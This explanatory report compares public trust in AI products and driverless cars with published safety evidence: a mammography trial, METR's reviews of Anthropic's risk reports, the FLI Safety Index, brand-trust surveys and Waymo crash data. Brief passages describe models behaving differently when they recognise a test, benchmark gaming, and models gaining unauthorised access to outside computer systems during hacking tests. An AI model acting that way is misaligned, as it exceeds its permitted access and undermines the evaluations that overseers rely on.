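The program's overall rate is just over half the nurses' rate, but it is more dangerous than the nurses for mild cases and twice as dangerous for severe ones. It looks safer overall only because nine in ten of its patients were mild cases. An honest company could publish the bottom row without realising that it is misleading.

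It takes a great many uses to measure how often a rare harm occurs. If a system has completed *n* independent uses without harming anyone, the highest harm rate compatible with that record, at the usual 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. A perfect record over 3,000 uses therefore cannot rule out a rate of one harm per 1,000 uses, which would mean 1,000 harms over a million uses.

### A trial of breast cancer screening

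Random assignment solves the problem of easy cases, because chance decides which patients the system gets. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026, *The Lancet*) reports a trial of this kind. Researchers randomly divided about 106,000 Swedish women into two groups. In one, two radiologists read each woman's scan, as is standard. In the other, software scored each scan for risk, and usually two radiologists read only the scans with the highest scores, while one read the rest. Interim results had shown that this cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, so the main safety question was whether they would miss more cancers.

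To find out, the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening is due.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists who used AI found a larger share of the cancers and raised no more false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common in their group, but not by a statistically significant margin. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI may have made no difference or even done slightly worse. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and it passed. That is good evidence that the hospitals could save the radiologists' time without missing many more cancers, but it doesn't establish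 that AI reduced the number missed.

The increase from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the women they screened had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have gone undetected until the next screening or later. Finding them early may have saved some women from harsher treatment. Other women may have been overdiagnosed and treated for a cancer that would never have made them ill. Telling these cases apart takes years of further follow-up.

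The trial supports trust in radiologists who use this software in a screening programme like Sweden's. It is not evidence about the software working alone, or about an app for detecting melanoma.

### Tests before release

A trial on this scale takes years, and AI companies release new models every few months. Most evidence about a new model therefore comes from tests that the developer or an outside group runs before release. Some tests measure how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses to help someone build a weapon. Others measure what it can do, on the reasoning that a model cannot cause certain disasters if it lacks the skills needed to cause them.

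METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 for its maker, Anthropic, before the model's release in June. METR gave it 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Setting such a limit requires tasks that the model clearly fails. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, but it also solved tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR could not set a limit. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement partly on the trend across earlier models and a little information from Anthropic.

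Passing a dangerous-capability test proves that a model has the capability, but failing one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may have given poor instructions or too little time. The model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this behaviour among its limitations and says it may be more common than the company believes.

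A company can also train a model to do well on a benchmark, a standard set of questions for testing its behaviour, without making it safer elsewhere. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders find it hard to tell whether this has happened. Benchmarks can also leave out the situations where people come to harm. A chatbot might refuse every blunt request for poison recipes in a test and still encourage a lonely user's delusions over months of conversation. A benchmark with only single questions would not detect this.

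### What auditors can see and publish

Auditors judge whether a developer's evidence supports the developer's conclusions. This matters most for catastrophic risks, where nobody can wait for enough harm to occur to measure its rate. One such risk is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

In the August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". It considers its models unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use covertly, and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If a model did try to do serious damage, the company thinks monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage. These layers of the argument are meant to back each other up, so that one weak layer need not lead to disaster.

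METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods behind it would have detected a higher risk.

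How far to trust the next model depends partly on why the current one is safe. If the current model is safe because it is aligned, a more capable version trained in the same way might be safe too. If it is safe because it isn't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each gain in capability leaves less reason to expect later models to be safe.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version alone would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring.

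Auditors have since gained more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's. The company said evaluators should not own shares in the firm they evaluate or depend on it financially. A team with extensive access to private data then studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but that the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold for automating research.

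Readers can check less of this work than METR could. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help rival developers move faster. This concern is legitimate, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could itself add to the danger. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers have to trust METR's judgement about the redacted evidence.

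Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and notice when an evaluator is too friendly to a company. She thinks companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. If she is right, an auditor's signature on such a claim provides less assurance than one on financial accounts, because accountants agree on how to calculate the figures.

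### Grading the companies

Some organisations rate companies instead of systems. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could threaten humanity), governance, and information sharing.

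The institute's staff gathered public documents, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June, and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each only in the areas they knew about. The institute set no weights for the indicators, so each expert decided which ones mattered most. It averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score, on a scale where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

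| Company | Overall score | Current harms | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B− | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D− | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C− | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C− | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D− | D− | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D− | No |

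The overall score is a poor guide to which chatbot is safest to use, since current harms make up only a sixth of it. Meta ranked fourth overall, above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but did worse than both on current harms. Even the current-harms grade mixes benchmark results and reported incidents with watermarking and military contracts. The Future of Life Institute warns that benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate the harm AI does.

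The index also rewards disclosure. The five companies that answered the survey all scored higher than the four that did not. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may have raised the grades of those that did. The institute admits that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor safety work, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. A secretive company with excellent safeguards would do badly under this method. A company can also publish an excellent policy and ignore it. The experts thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it.

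Another objection is that the grades are opinions. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that everyone chose a C or that the panel split between A and F. But grading requires judgement when no agreed measure exists, and the institute publishes the evidence it gave the experts, so critics can grade the companies themselves.

Critics can also object that two indicators reflect the publisher's interests. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The other is whether it endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject that proposal and still sell a safe product. These indicators probably have little effect on the overall scores, though. If all ten information-sharing indicators counted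 equally, going from an F to an A on both would add about 0.13 to a company's overall score. That could reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud but would not lift Google DeepMind above OpenAI.

A publisher that worries about AI may also choose experts who share its worries and grade harshly. If they are equally harsh on every company, the scores will be too low but the ranking won't change. The ranking is therefore more useful than the fact that no company got above a C+, at least where the gaps between companies are large.

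### Incidents without a denominator

On 30 July 2026, eight weeks after the index stopped collecting evidence, its top-ranked company, Anthropic, disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes these and a fourth that the company found later. All four happened during tests that an outside partner had built to measure hacking ability. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

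Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. This search missed some relevant transcripts, and the fourth incident, from January, was among them. The count rose because the company searched more thoroughly, not because its models had become more dangerous. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other cases as severe.

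These numbers give two very different rates. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, which looks about 2,500 times safer, although the incidents are nearly the same. The larger total includes many transcripts in which the model had no chance to break into anything. A more useful denominator would be the number of hacking tests in which a model had internet access. Even that rate would not apply to ordinary users, because Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards it puts on released models.

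Comparing incident counts also makes careless companies look safer than careful ones, because a company that checks 481 million transcripts and publishes what it finds will have a longer list of incidents than a company that checks none. The index gives credit for disclosure, so it would tend to favour the careful company. A count is most useful for showing that something can happen at all. After July, for example, it was clear that Anthropic's models had broken into real systems during testing.

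### When the evidence is thin

The invented auditor checked 100 answers from the health assistant Alder and found 95 safe. Allowing for chance, the true share of safe answers is probably between 89% and 98%. If she had found 19 safe answers in a sample of 20, which is also 95%, the range would have been about 76% to 99%. The public's estimate of 80% counted as undertrust when the auditor's figure was treated as exact, but it would be compatible with the evidence from only 20 answers. Calibrated trust is therefore a range of acceptable levels, which gets wider as the evidence gets weaker.

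There is no sample of past catastrophes from which to calculate a range for catastrophic risk, so estimates depend on experts' arguments, which can change quickly. A blog post about the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. Anthropic also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after disclosing that its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous content, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. People who relied on the earlier rating had followed published evidence that was wrong.

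A member of the public who tentatively believes that the July models posed a low risk agrees with METR's best guess. The evidence gives much less support to someone who is sure of it, or who assumes that next year's models will be equally safe. If no catastrophe follows, that person will have been lucky, or right for reasons she didn't know. The same standard applies to people who are certain that AI companies have already lost control of their models.

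When the evidence supports neither trust nor distrust, "not sure" may be the best-calibrated answer to a pollster. That answer doesn't necessarily mean the respondent is poorly informed. METR's reviewers had read Anthropic's internal report and were still not confident that its methods would have caught a higher risk. People who are unsure still have to decide what to do. Someone unsure whether a chatbot's recipes are any good can try one, but a government unsure whether a model could cause a catastrophe has a strong reason to demand more evidence before the model is released.

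## Comparing trust with safety, with worked examples

This section compares trust with safety using three sets of published figures, which cover six AI companies, one chatbot in 28 countries, and driverless cars. Each set measures trust and safety in different units, so the comparisons rely on rankings and direction of change. The correlations below, and any other calculations not credited to a source, were made for this report.

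### Ranking six AI companies

Laughlin's brand figures for Morning Consult cover six of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in summer 2026. If Americans trusted the safer companies more, the two lists would be in a similar order.

| Company | Safety score | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Net trust | Awareness-adjusted trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 17% | 9% | 73% | +8 | 65% |
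| OpenAI | 2.28 | 32% | 23% | 44% | +9 | 58% |
| Google | 2.01 | 38% | 15% | 47% | +23 | 72% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 38% | 30% | 32% | +8 | 56% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 9% | 11% | 80% | −2 | 45% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 16% | 16% | 68% | 0 | 50% |

The trust figures are from March and April 2026. Laughlin's chart leaves out the share who trust xAI "a lot", which must be 3% for the answers to add up to 100%. The two lists also don't match exactly, because Morning Consult asked about the products Gemini and Meta AI, while the institute graded the companies that make them. People can trust a product more than its maker. ChatGPT's net trust in the United States is 18.0, twice that of OpenAI.

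Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. To calculate it, rank the companies on each measure, find the difference *d* between each company's two ranks, square the differences and add them up. With *n* companies, the correlation is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / *n*(*n*² − 1).

Squaring makes one large disagreement count for more than several small ones. Tied companies each get the average of the ranks they occupy. Google and Meta tie for first on the percentage of people who trust them, so each gets a rank of 1.5.

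| Company | Safety rank | Rank by share who trust | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Meta | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| xAI | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | | 20.5 |

For six companies, *n*(*n*² − 1) is 210, so the correlation is 1 − 123/210, or 0.41. The same steps with the other trust measures give very different correlations. The last column of the next table uses the institute's grade for current harms instead of the overall safety score, which is further from what a user would want to know. Those letter grades contain more ties, so that column uses a version of the formula that allows for them.

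| Measure of opinion | Correlation with overall safety score | Correlation with current-harms grade |
|---|---|---|
| Share who trust | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Net trust | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Awareness-adjusted trust | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Share with any opinion | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Working from the same interviews, one journalist could use the first row to report that public trust has little to do with safety, and another could use the third to report that the public judges safety rather well.

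Anthropic accounts for most of the disagreement between the trust and safety rankings. It has the best safety score, but only 17% of Americans trust it, because 73% have no opinion of it. Ranking companies by the share of people who trust them treats people with no opinion the same as people who distrust the company. Leaving them out moves Anthropic from fourth place to second in trust. The share who trust a company correlates at 0.84 with the share who have any opinion of it, so it largely reflects how well known the company is. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because anyone who trusts a company has an opinion of it.

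Awareness-adjusted trust is therefore the better measure of whether people who know these companies prefer the safer ones. But different people know different companies. The Americans who have heard of Anthropic may be richer than average, and richer Americans trust AI brands more. Average net trust is 23.7 among people earning $100,000 or more and 7.8 among those earning less than $50,000. Anthropic's 65% could partly reflect who has heard of it. That can't be the whole explanation, because even fewer people have an opinion of xAI, which comes last.

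The plain share of Americans who trust a company is a better guide to where misplaced trust could do the most damage. More than twice as many Americans trust Meta as trust Anthropic, although Meta's safety score is half of Anthropic's.

### How much six companies can prove

None of these correlations is strong enough to rule out chance. Six companies can be ranked in 720 orders. If trust were unrelated to safety, each order would be equally likely, and 74 of them, about one in ten, give a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.77. Researchers usually want that chance to be below one in twenty, which with six companies requires a correlation of at least 0.886. The 0.88 for current harms falls just short. It is also the highest of six correlations between trust and safety, and calculating more correlations makes it more likely that one will be high by chance.

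The net-trust correlation is also fragile because OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic are within about a point of each other, a smaller difference than surveys of this kind can reliably detect. Laughlin's chart places Meta just above Anthropic, presumably based on unrounded figures, and breaking the tie that way lowers the correlation from 0.64 to 0.54. The correlation would be 0.77 if the true order of the three were Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, and 0.43 if that order were reversed.

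So the data fit both a public that follows safety fairly closely and one that ignores it. Data on more companies would help, but Morning Consult's list of leading brands doesn't include Mistral, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, and few Americans would have an opinion of them anyway. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show what causes the trust. Morning Consult asks whether people trust a brand "to do the right thing", and respondents could be thinking of its honesty, its politics or its owner's behaviour. In the terms used earlier, the trust might be well calibrated in its ranking of companies but still unwarranted.

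### Did trust fall when safety grades fell?

Comparing changes over time is a stricter test, because a company's fame and general reputation change slowly. The institute publishes each company's previous grade, from winter 2025, and Laughlin reports the change in each brand's net trust over a year.

| Company | Safety grade, winter 2025 to summer 2026 | Change in net trust, April 2025 to April 2026 |
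|---|---|---|
| Google | C to C | +6.0 |
| Anthropic | C+ to C+ | +1.4 |
| DeepSeek | D to F | −1.5 |
| OpenAI | C+ to C | −2.2 |
| Meta | D to D+ | −5.0 |
| xAI | D to F | −5.5 |

The three companies whose grades fell also lost trust, and the two whose grades held steady gained it. Only Meta broke the pattern, since its grade improved but its trust fell by five points. At first, this looks like good evidence that the public noticed the changes.

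But most AI brands lost trust that year, whatever happened to their grades. Four of these six did, so three picked at random would all have lost trust one time in five. The sizes of the changes don't match very well either. DeepSeek's grade fell as far as xAI's, but DeepSeek lost about a quarter as much trust. Google gained more trust than any other brand, though its grade didn't change.

The dates are a bigger problem, because the trust figures start in April 2025, well before the institute issued its winter grades, and stop in April 2026, while the institute collected evidence for its summer grades until June. The summer grades may therefore reflect things companies did after the last trust survey. Letter grades also hide small changes, and a grade can fall because the experts have become stricter or the company has become more secretive. A proper test would need trust surveys just before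 and just after a well-publicised change in a company's safety record.

### One chatbot in 28 countries

Comparing trust in ChatGPT across countries is a simpler test than comparing companies, whose products differ in many ways, because people in every country use largely the same software. If ChatGPT's safety determined how much people trust it, trust should be similar everywhere.

It is nothing of the kind. In Laughlin's figures, ChatGPT's net trust runs from 80.4 in Nigeria to 3.0 in Canada.

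| Country | Net trust in ChatGPT, 2026 | Change since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 80.4 | Not published |
| India | 72.5 | +9.9 |
| Brazil | 55.5 | +8.2 |
| Indonesia | 54.8 | +11.0 |
| South Korea | 47.1 | +4.9 |
| Germany | 21.8 | +4.5 |
| Japan | 21.0 | Not published |
| United States | 18.0 | −1.4 |
| United Kingdom | 11.2 | +4.6 |
| Australia | 6.7 | −6.5 |
| Canada | 3.0 | −3.1 |

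Net trust has a range of 77 points across the 28 countries, but only 25 among the six companies in the United States, whose safety scores run from 2.66 down to 0.47. Because 28 countries will tend to have a wider range than six companies, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is a fairer comparison. It is about 21 points for the countries and 8 for the companies, so where respondents live makes far more difference to the answer than which company they are judging.

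Trust also varies a good deal within countries. In the United Kingdom, net trust in ChatGPT is 25.8 among people aged 30 to 44 and −6.5 among those aged 65 and over. OpenAI offers both groups the same product, so a difference in the product's safety can't explain the gap.

Differences in the software's safety between languages don't explain the overall pattern of trust. Chatbots may well make more mistakes, or have weaker safeguards, in a language such as Thai, because developers have less text for training and testing than they do in English. But if this explained the trust figures, trust would be highest in the English-speaking countries. It averages 9.7 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, and about 41 in the other 24 countries. Nigeria has the highest trust, although English is an official language there, as it is in Canada. Language differences might explain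 some smaller gaps, such as the one between Germany and South Korea, though nobody has shown that they do.

Another reply is that ChatGPT does more good in some places than in others. For someone who lives a day's journey from a doctor, the alternative to a chatbot's advice may be no advice. She could sensibly trust it more than a Canadian with a clinic down the road, even if it gives them both the same answers. This is the best of the replies, and it is a good reason not to accuse Nigerians of overtrust. But it attributes the difference in trust to people's circumstances, so the trust figure is still a poor sign of safety. We can learn something from Nigeria's 80.4 about what Nigerians need, but very little about how often ChatGPT is wrong. Needs don't explain everything, either. Net trust is more than twice as high in South Korea as in Japan, though both are rich countries with good health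 care.

The last reply is that people in different countries use answer scales differently, as Edelman's Chinese results suggested. Changes over time can test this, because a steady habit of giving high or low scores doesn't affect them. In the 15 countries with published changes, the change in net trust in ChatGPT ranged from a rise of 11.0 points in Indonesia to a fall of 6.5 in Australia, even though users in both were getting largely the same updates. Respondents also do not seem to give every brand the same high marks out of habit. In Vietnam, Gemini gained 31.2 points in a year and ChatGPT gained 5.7.

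People's answering habits could still inflate the levels. But even if those habits account for half of the gap between Nigeria and Canada, the other half, about 39 points, would exceed the whole range among the six companies.

Low net trust scores are harder to interpret than high ones. Nigeria's score of 80.4 means that at least 80.4% of respondents trust ChatGPT. Canada's 3.0 could mean that 40% trust it and 37% distrust it, or that 10% trust it, 7% distrust it and the rest have no opinion. Laughlin doesn't give the shares for each country, so the low scores may reflect indifference as much as suspicion.

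### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars have the best safety evidence of the three examples. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its figures online. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They were involved in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

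Multiplying each rate by the mileage gives about 182 crashes for Waymo and about 1,023 for human drivers over the same distance. That is 841 fewer crashes, or 82% fewer. For crashes in which someone was seriously hurt or killed, the reduction was 95%. These counts include crashes that were another driver's fault.

The 82% reduction is an average across quite different cities. The reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Waymo's crash rates in the two cities were fairly close (0.67 and 0.86), but the human rates were 6.71 and 2.49, so part of Waymo's advantage in San Francisco comes from how often human drivers crash there.

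Waymo also raised the human rate to allow for crashes that drivers don't report to the police, about 32% of those with injuries by a federal estimate. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would be 74%. Sceptics can use this lower figure, although it assumes that human drivers report every injury. For crashes in which an airbag went off, which Waymo counts without adjustment, the reduction is also 82%.

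### Can the company's own figures be trusted?

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, published an independent check. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the description in each crash report that federal rules require companies to file. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had not been covered in expensive sensors. This let them compare Waymo's crashes with ordinary police records without estimating how many crashes human drivers had not reported. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and they counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

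| | Waymo's analysis | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction in injury crashes | 82% | 81% |

The two analyses define crashes differently, so their rates differ, but the reductions are almost the same. Teoh and colleagues found 68% fewer crashes of any severity that someone would report, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Austin was the exception, with a Waymo crash rate 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

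Even this check relied on Waymo for the mileage, because no national rule requires companies to report it. But Waymo could not plausibly have produced the result by overstating its mileage, because its cars would match the injury-crash rate of human drivers only if they had driven less than a fifth of the miles it reports.

Other qualifications are more serious. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody in them, so fewer people could be hurt. This is a real benefit, but it doesn't come from better driving, so the 68% is a better guide to driving skill than the 81%. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A sober and careful driver may be considerably safer than that average, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not by itself make a driverless car "safe". In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than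 people* (IIHS, 2026), IIHS president David Harkey similarly called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

Fatal crashes are too rare to compare yet. Human drivers in the study were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or one in every 45 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in about 50 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, that record cannot exclude a rate of 0.06 per million, nearly three times the human rate. Waymo doesn't report a separate result for deaths, and says it has not driven far enough to produce a statistically significant one.

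### Freeways and recalls

Both comparisons above leave out freeways, where Waymo had driven relatively little. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), several cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

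The ban is consistent with the 82% figure. The figure excludes the kind of road the ban covers, and because it counts injuries, it would miss a car that drives into a closed road without hitting anyone. But the ban shows that a harm rate is an incomplete measure of safety. A car that ignores a police roadblock could kill a construction worker, and regulators have good reason to act before that happens.

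By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of them with no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). A recall is a maker's formal notice of a defect, and like an incident count, it is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the company looks for defects. Recalls also show that the software changes. Waymo's headline figure pools nearly all its driverless miles, so recent problems barely affect it. If a bad update had doubled the crash rate over the last tenth of those miles, the reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 80%.

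### Are people too afraid of driverless cars?

Most Americans are reluctant to ride in a self-driving vehicle. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that in early 2025, 13% of drivers surveyed by AAA, the American motoring organisation, would trust riding in one, up from 9% a year before. Another 61% were afraid and 26% were unsure, according to InsideEVs. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 71% of adults said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in one, 16% somewhat comfortable, and 7% very or extremely comfortable. Because a person can feel uncomfortable without being afraid, the difference between 61% and 71% is not a sign of growing fear.

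The 71% and the 82% don't show that the public is irrational, because they measure different things and are about different cars. Pew asked about "a driverless car", which could be any make, anywhere. Waymo's record covers one company in five metropolitan areas with almost no snow. Other companies' records have been worse or are unknown. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise stopped its driverless service that October. Most of Waymo's competitors publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Someone in Minnesota who is wary of driverless cars in general isn't ignoring the evidence, because there is hardly any evidence about the cars she might meet. The same is true of people in Britain, where Waymo drove none of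 its published miles. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, the British were the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports how much respondents trusted each level of automation "to reduce the likelihood of a crash happening", after watching a video about the levels. Level 2 systems steer and control the speed while a human driver stays in charge. Level 4 cars, such as Waymo's, drive themselves under certain conditions, and Level 5 cars, which do not exist yet, would do so anywhere. Between 2019 and 2025, trust in Level 2 rose, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell.

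Over those years, Waymo's driverless mileage went from almost nothing to tens of millions of miles, with far fewer crashes than human drivers have. Trust and the best available evidence about Level 4 moved in opposite directions, which is movement drift. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety thinks news of crashes and of bad driving by robotaxis, such as passing stopped school buses, probably contributed to the fall in trust. Some of the fall may have been justified, because the question covered every Level 4 car and the Cruise case was real evidence about one of them. But in October 2026, *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reported that Americans may be warming to self-driving cars.

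The fairest comparison uses people who live where Waymo operates and are thinking of its cars. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 people in Los Angeles County between February and May 2026. Only 5% had recently used a driverless taxi, and most were sceptical of the safety of services such as Waymo. Waymo's figures show that its cars had 65% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same city. Teoh and colleagues, using less data, found 71% fewer crashes of all kinds there. This is the clearest case of undertrust in the three examples if the sceptics meant that the cars are more dangerous than ordinary traffic. But they may have meant that the cars are not yet safe enough, which crash rates alone cannot disprove.

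San Franciscans are friendlier to self-driving cars. Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars* describes a San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, in which 42% called the cars a good thing, 39% had mixed feelings and 18% reacted negatively. Waymo's figures for injury crashes show a larger advantage over human drivers in San Francisco than in Los Angeles, but Teoh and colleagues found a smaller one for crashes of all kinds (35% fewer in San Francisco, 71% fewer in Los Angeles). The two polls also asked different questions, so they cannot show that San Franciscans are friendlier because the cars are safer there. Residents may just be used to the cars. In a University of Texas survey of 8,567 people by the TBD National Center, those who had ridden in a driverless car were about three times as likely as those who hadn't to feel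 comfortable riding alone in one, though people who already felt comfortable were presumably more willing to try it.

For an individual passenger, the risk of injury is small with or without a human driver. On a five-mile trip at the rates Waymo reports, the chance of a crash that injures anyone is about one in 300,000 for a Waymo and one in 53,000 for an average human driver. But most people who need a ride are choosing between a Waymo and a taxi or an Uber. Taxi and Uber drivers may be better or worse than average, and Waymo says there are no public data for calculating their crash rates.

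## Finding out whether brand, familiarity or presentation moves trust

The AI companies that most Americans trust are largely the ones that most Americans know. Familiarity may cause trust, since people tend to feel safer with a name they have heard often. Trust may also make a company better known, if people who like its product tell their friends. Or people may learn from use how well a product works, and well-known products have more users. The explanation matters for safety because a company can gain trust by advertising if familiarity causes it. Trust based on use should fall when the product gets worse, at least if users notice.

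A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and most of the research consists of surveys. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, and only 12.4% used survey experiments, in which researchers show different versions of a question to different groups.

To find out whether a cue such as a brand name affects trust, a researcher has to change the cue and hold the system's quality fixed. Changing the quality and holding the cue fixed also helps, because the researcher can then compare the two effects. In a hypothetical experiment, four randomly chosen groups each read 20 answers from a health chatbot. Two groups get a set with 19 safe answers, and two get a set with 14. In each pair, one group sees a famous company's name on the answers and the other sees an unknown name.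 Everyone then estimates how many of the chatbot's next 100 answers would be safe to follow.

| Answers shown | Average estimate, famous name | Average estimate, unknown name |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 safe | 88 | 76 |
| 14 of 20 safe | 84 | 72 |

The famous name raises the estimate by 12 points, even though the answers are identical. A fall in safety from 95% to 70% lowers it by only 4. In Jacovi and Miller's terms, little of this trust is warranted, because it would hardly fall if the chatbot became much less safe. Few real studies vary both the cue and the level of safety, so most can show that a cue matters but not whether it matters more than safety.

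### How much of the trust in ChatGPT is fame?

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) asked about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) whether they trusted particular AI products. On average, 29% trusted ChatGPT, 18% trusted Google's Gemini, 12% trusted Microsoft's Copilot and 12% trusted Meta AI. Most other brands were below 10%, mainly because few people had heard of them.

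The institute also published net trust, which makes it possible to work out the last two columns below.

| Brand | Trust | Net trust | Distrust | Awareness-adjusted trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29% | +12 | 17% | 63% |
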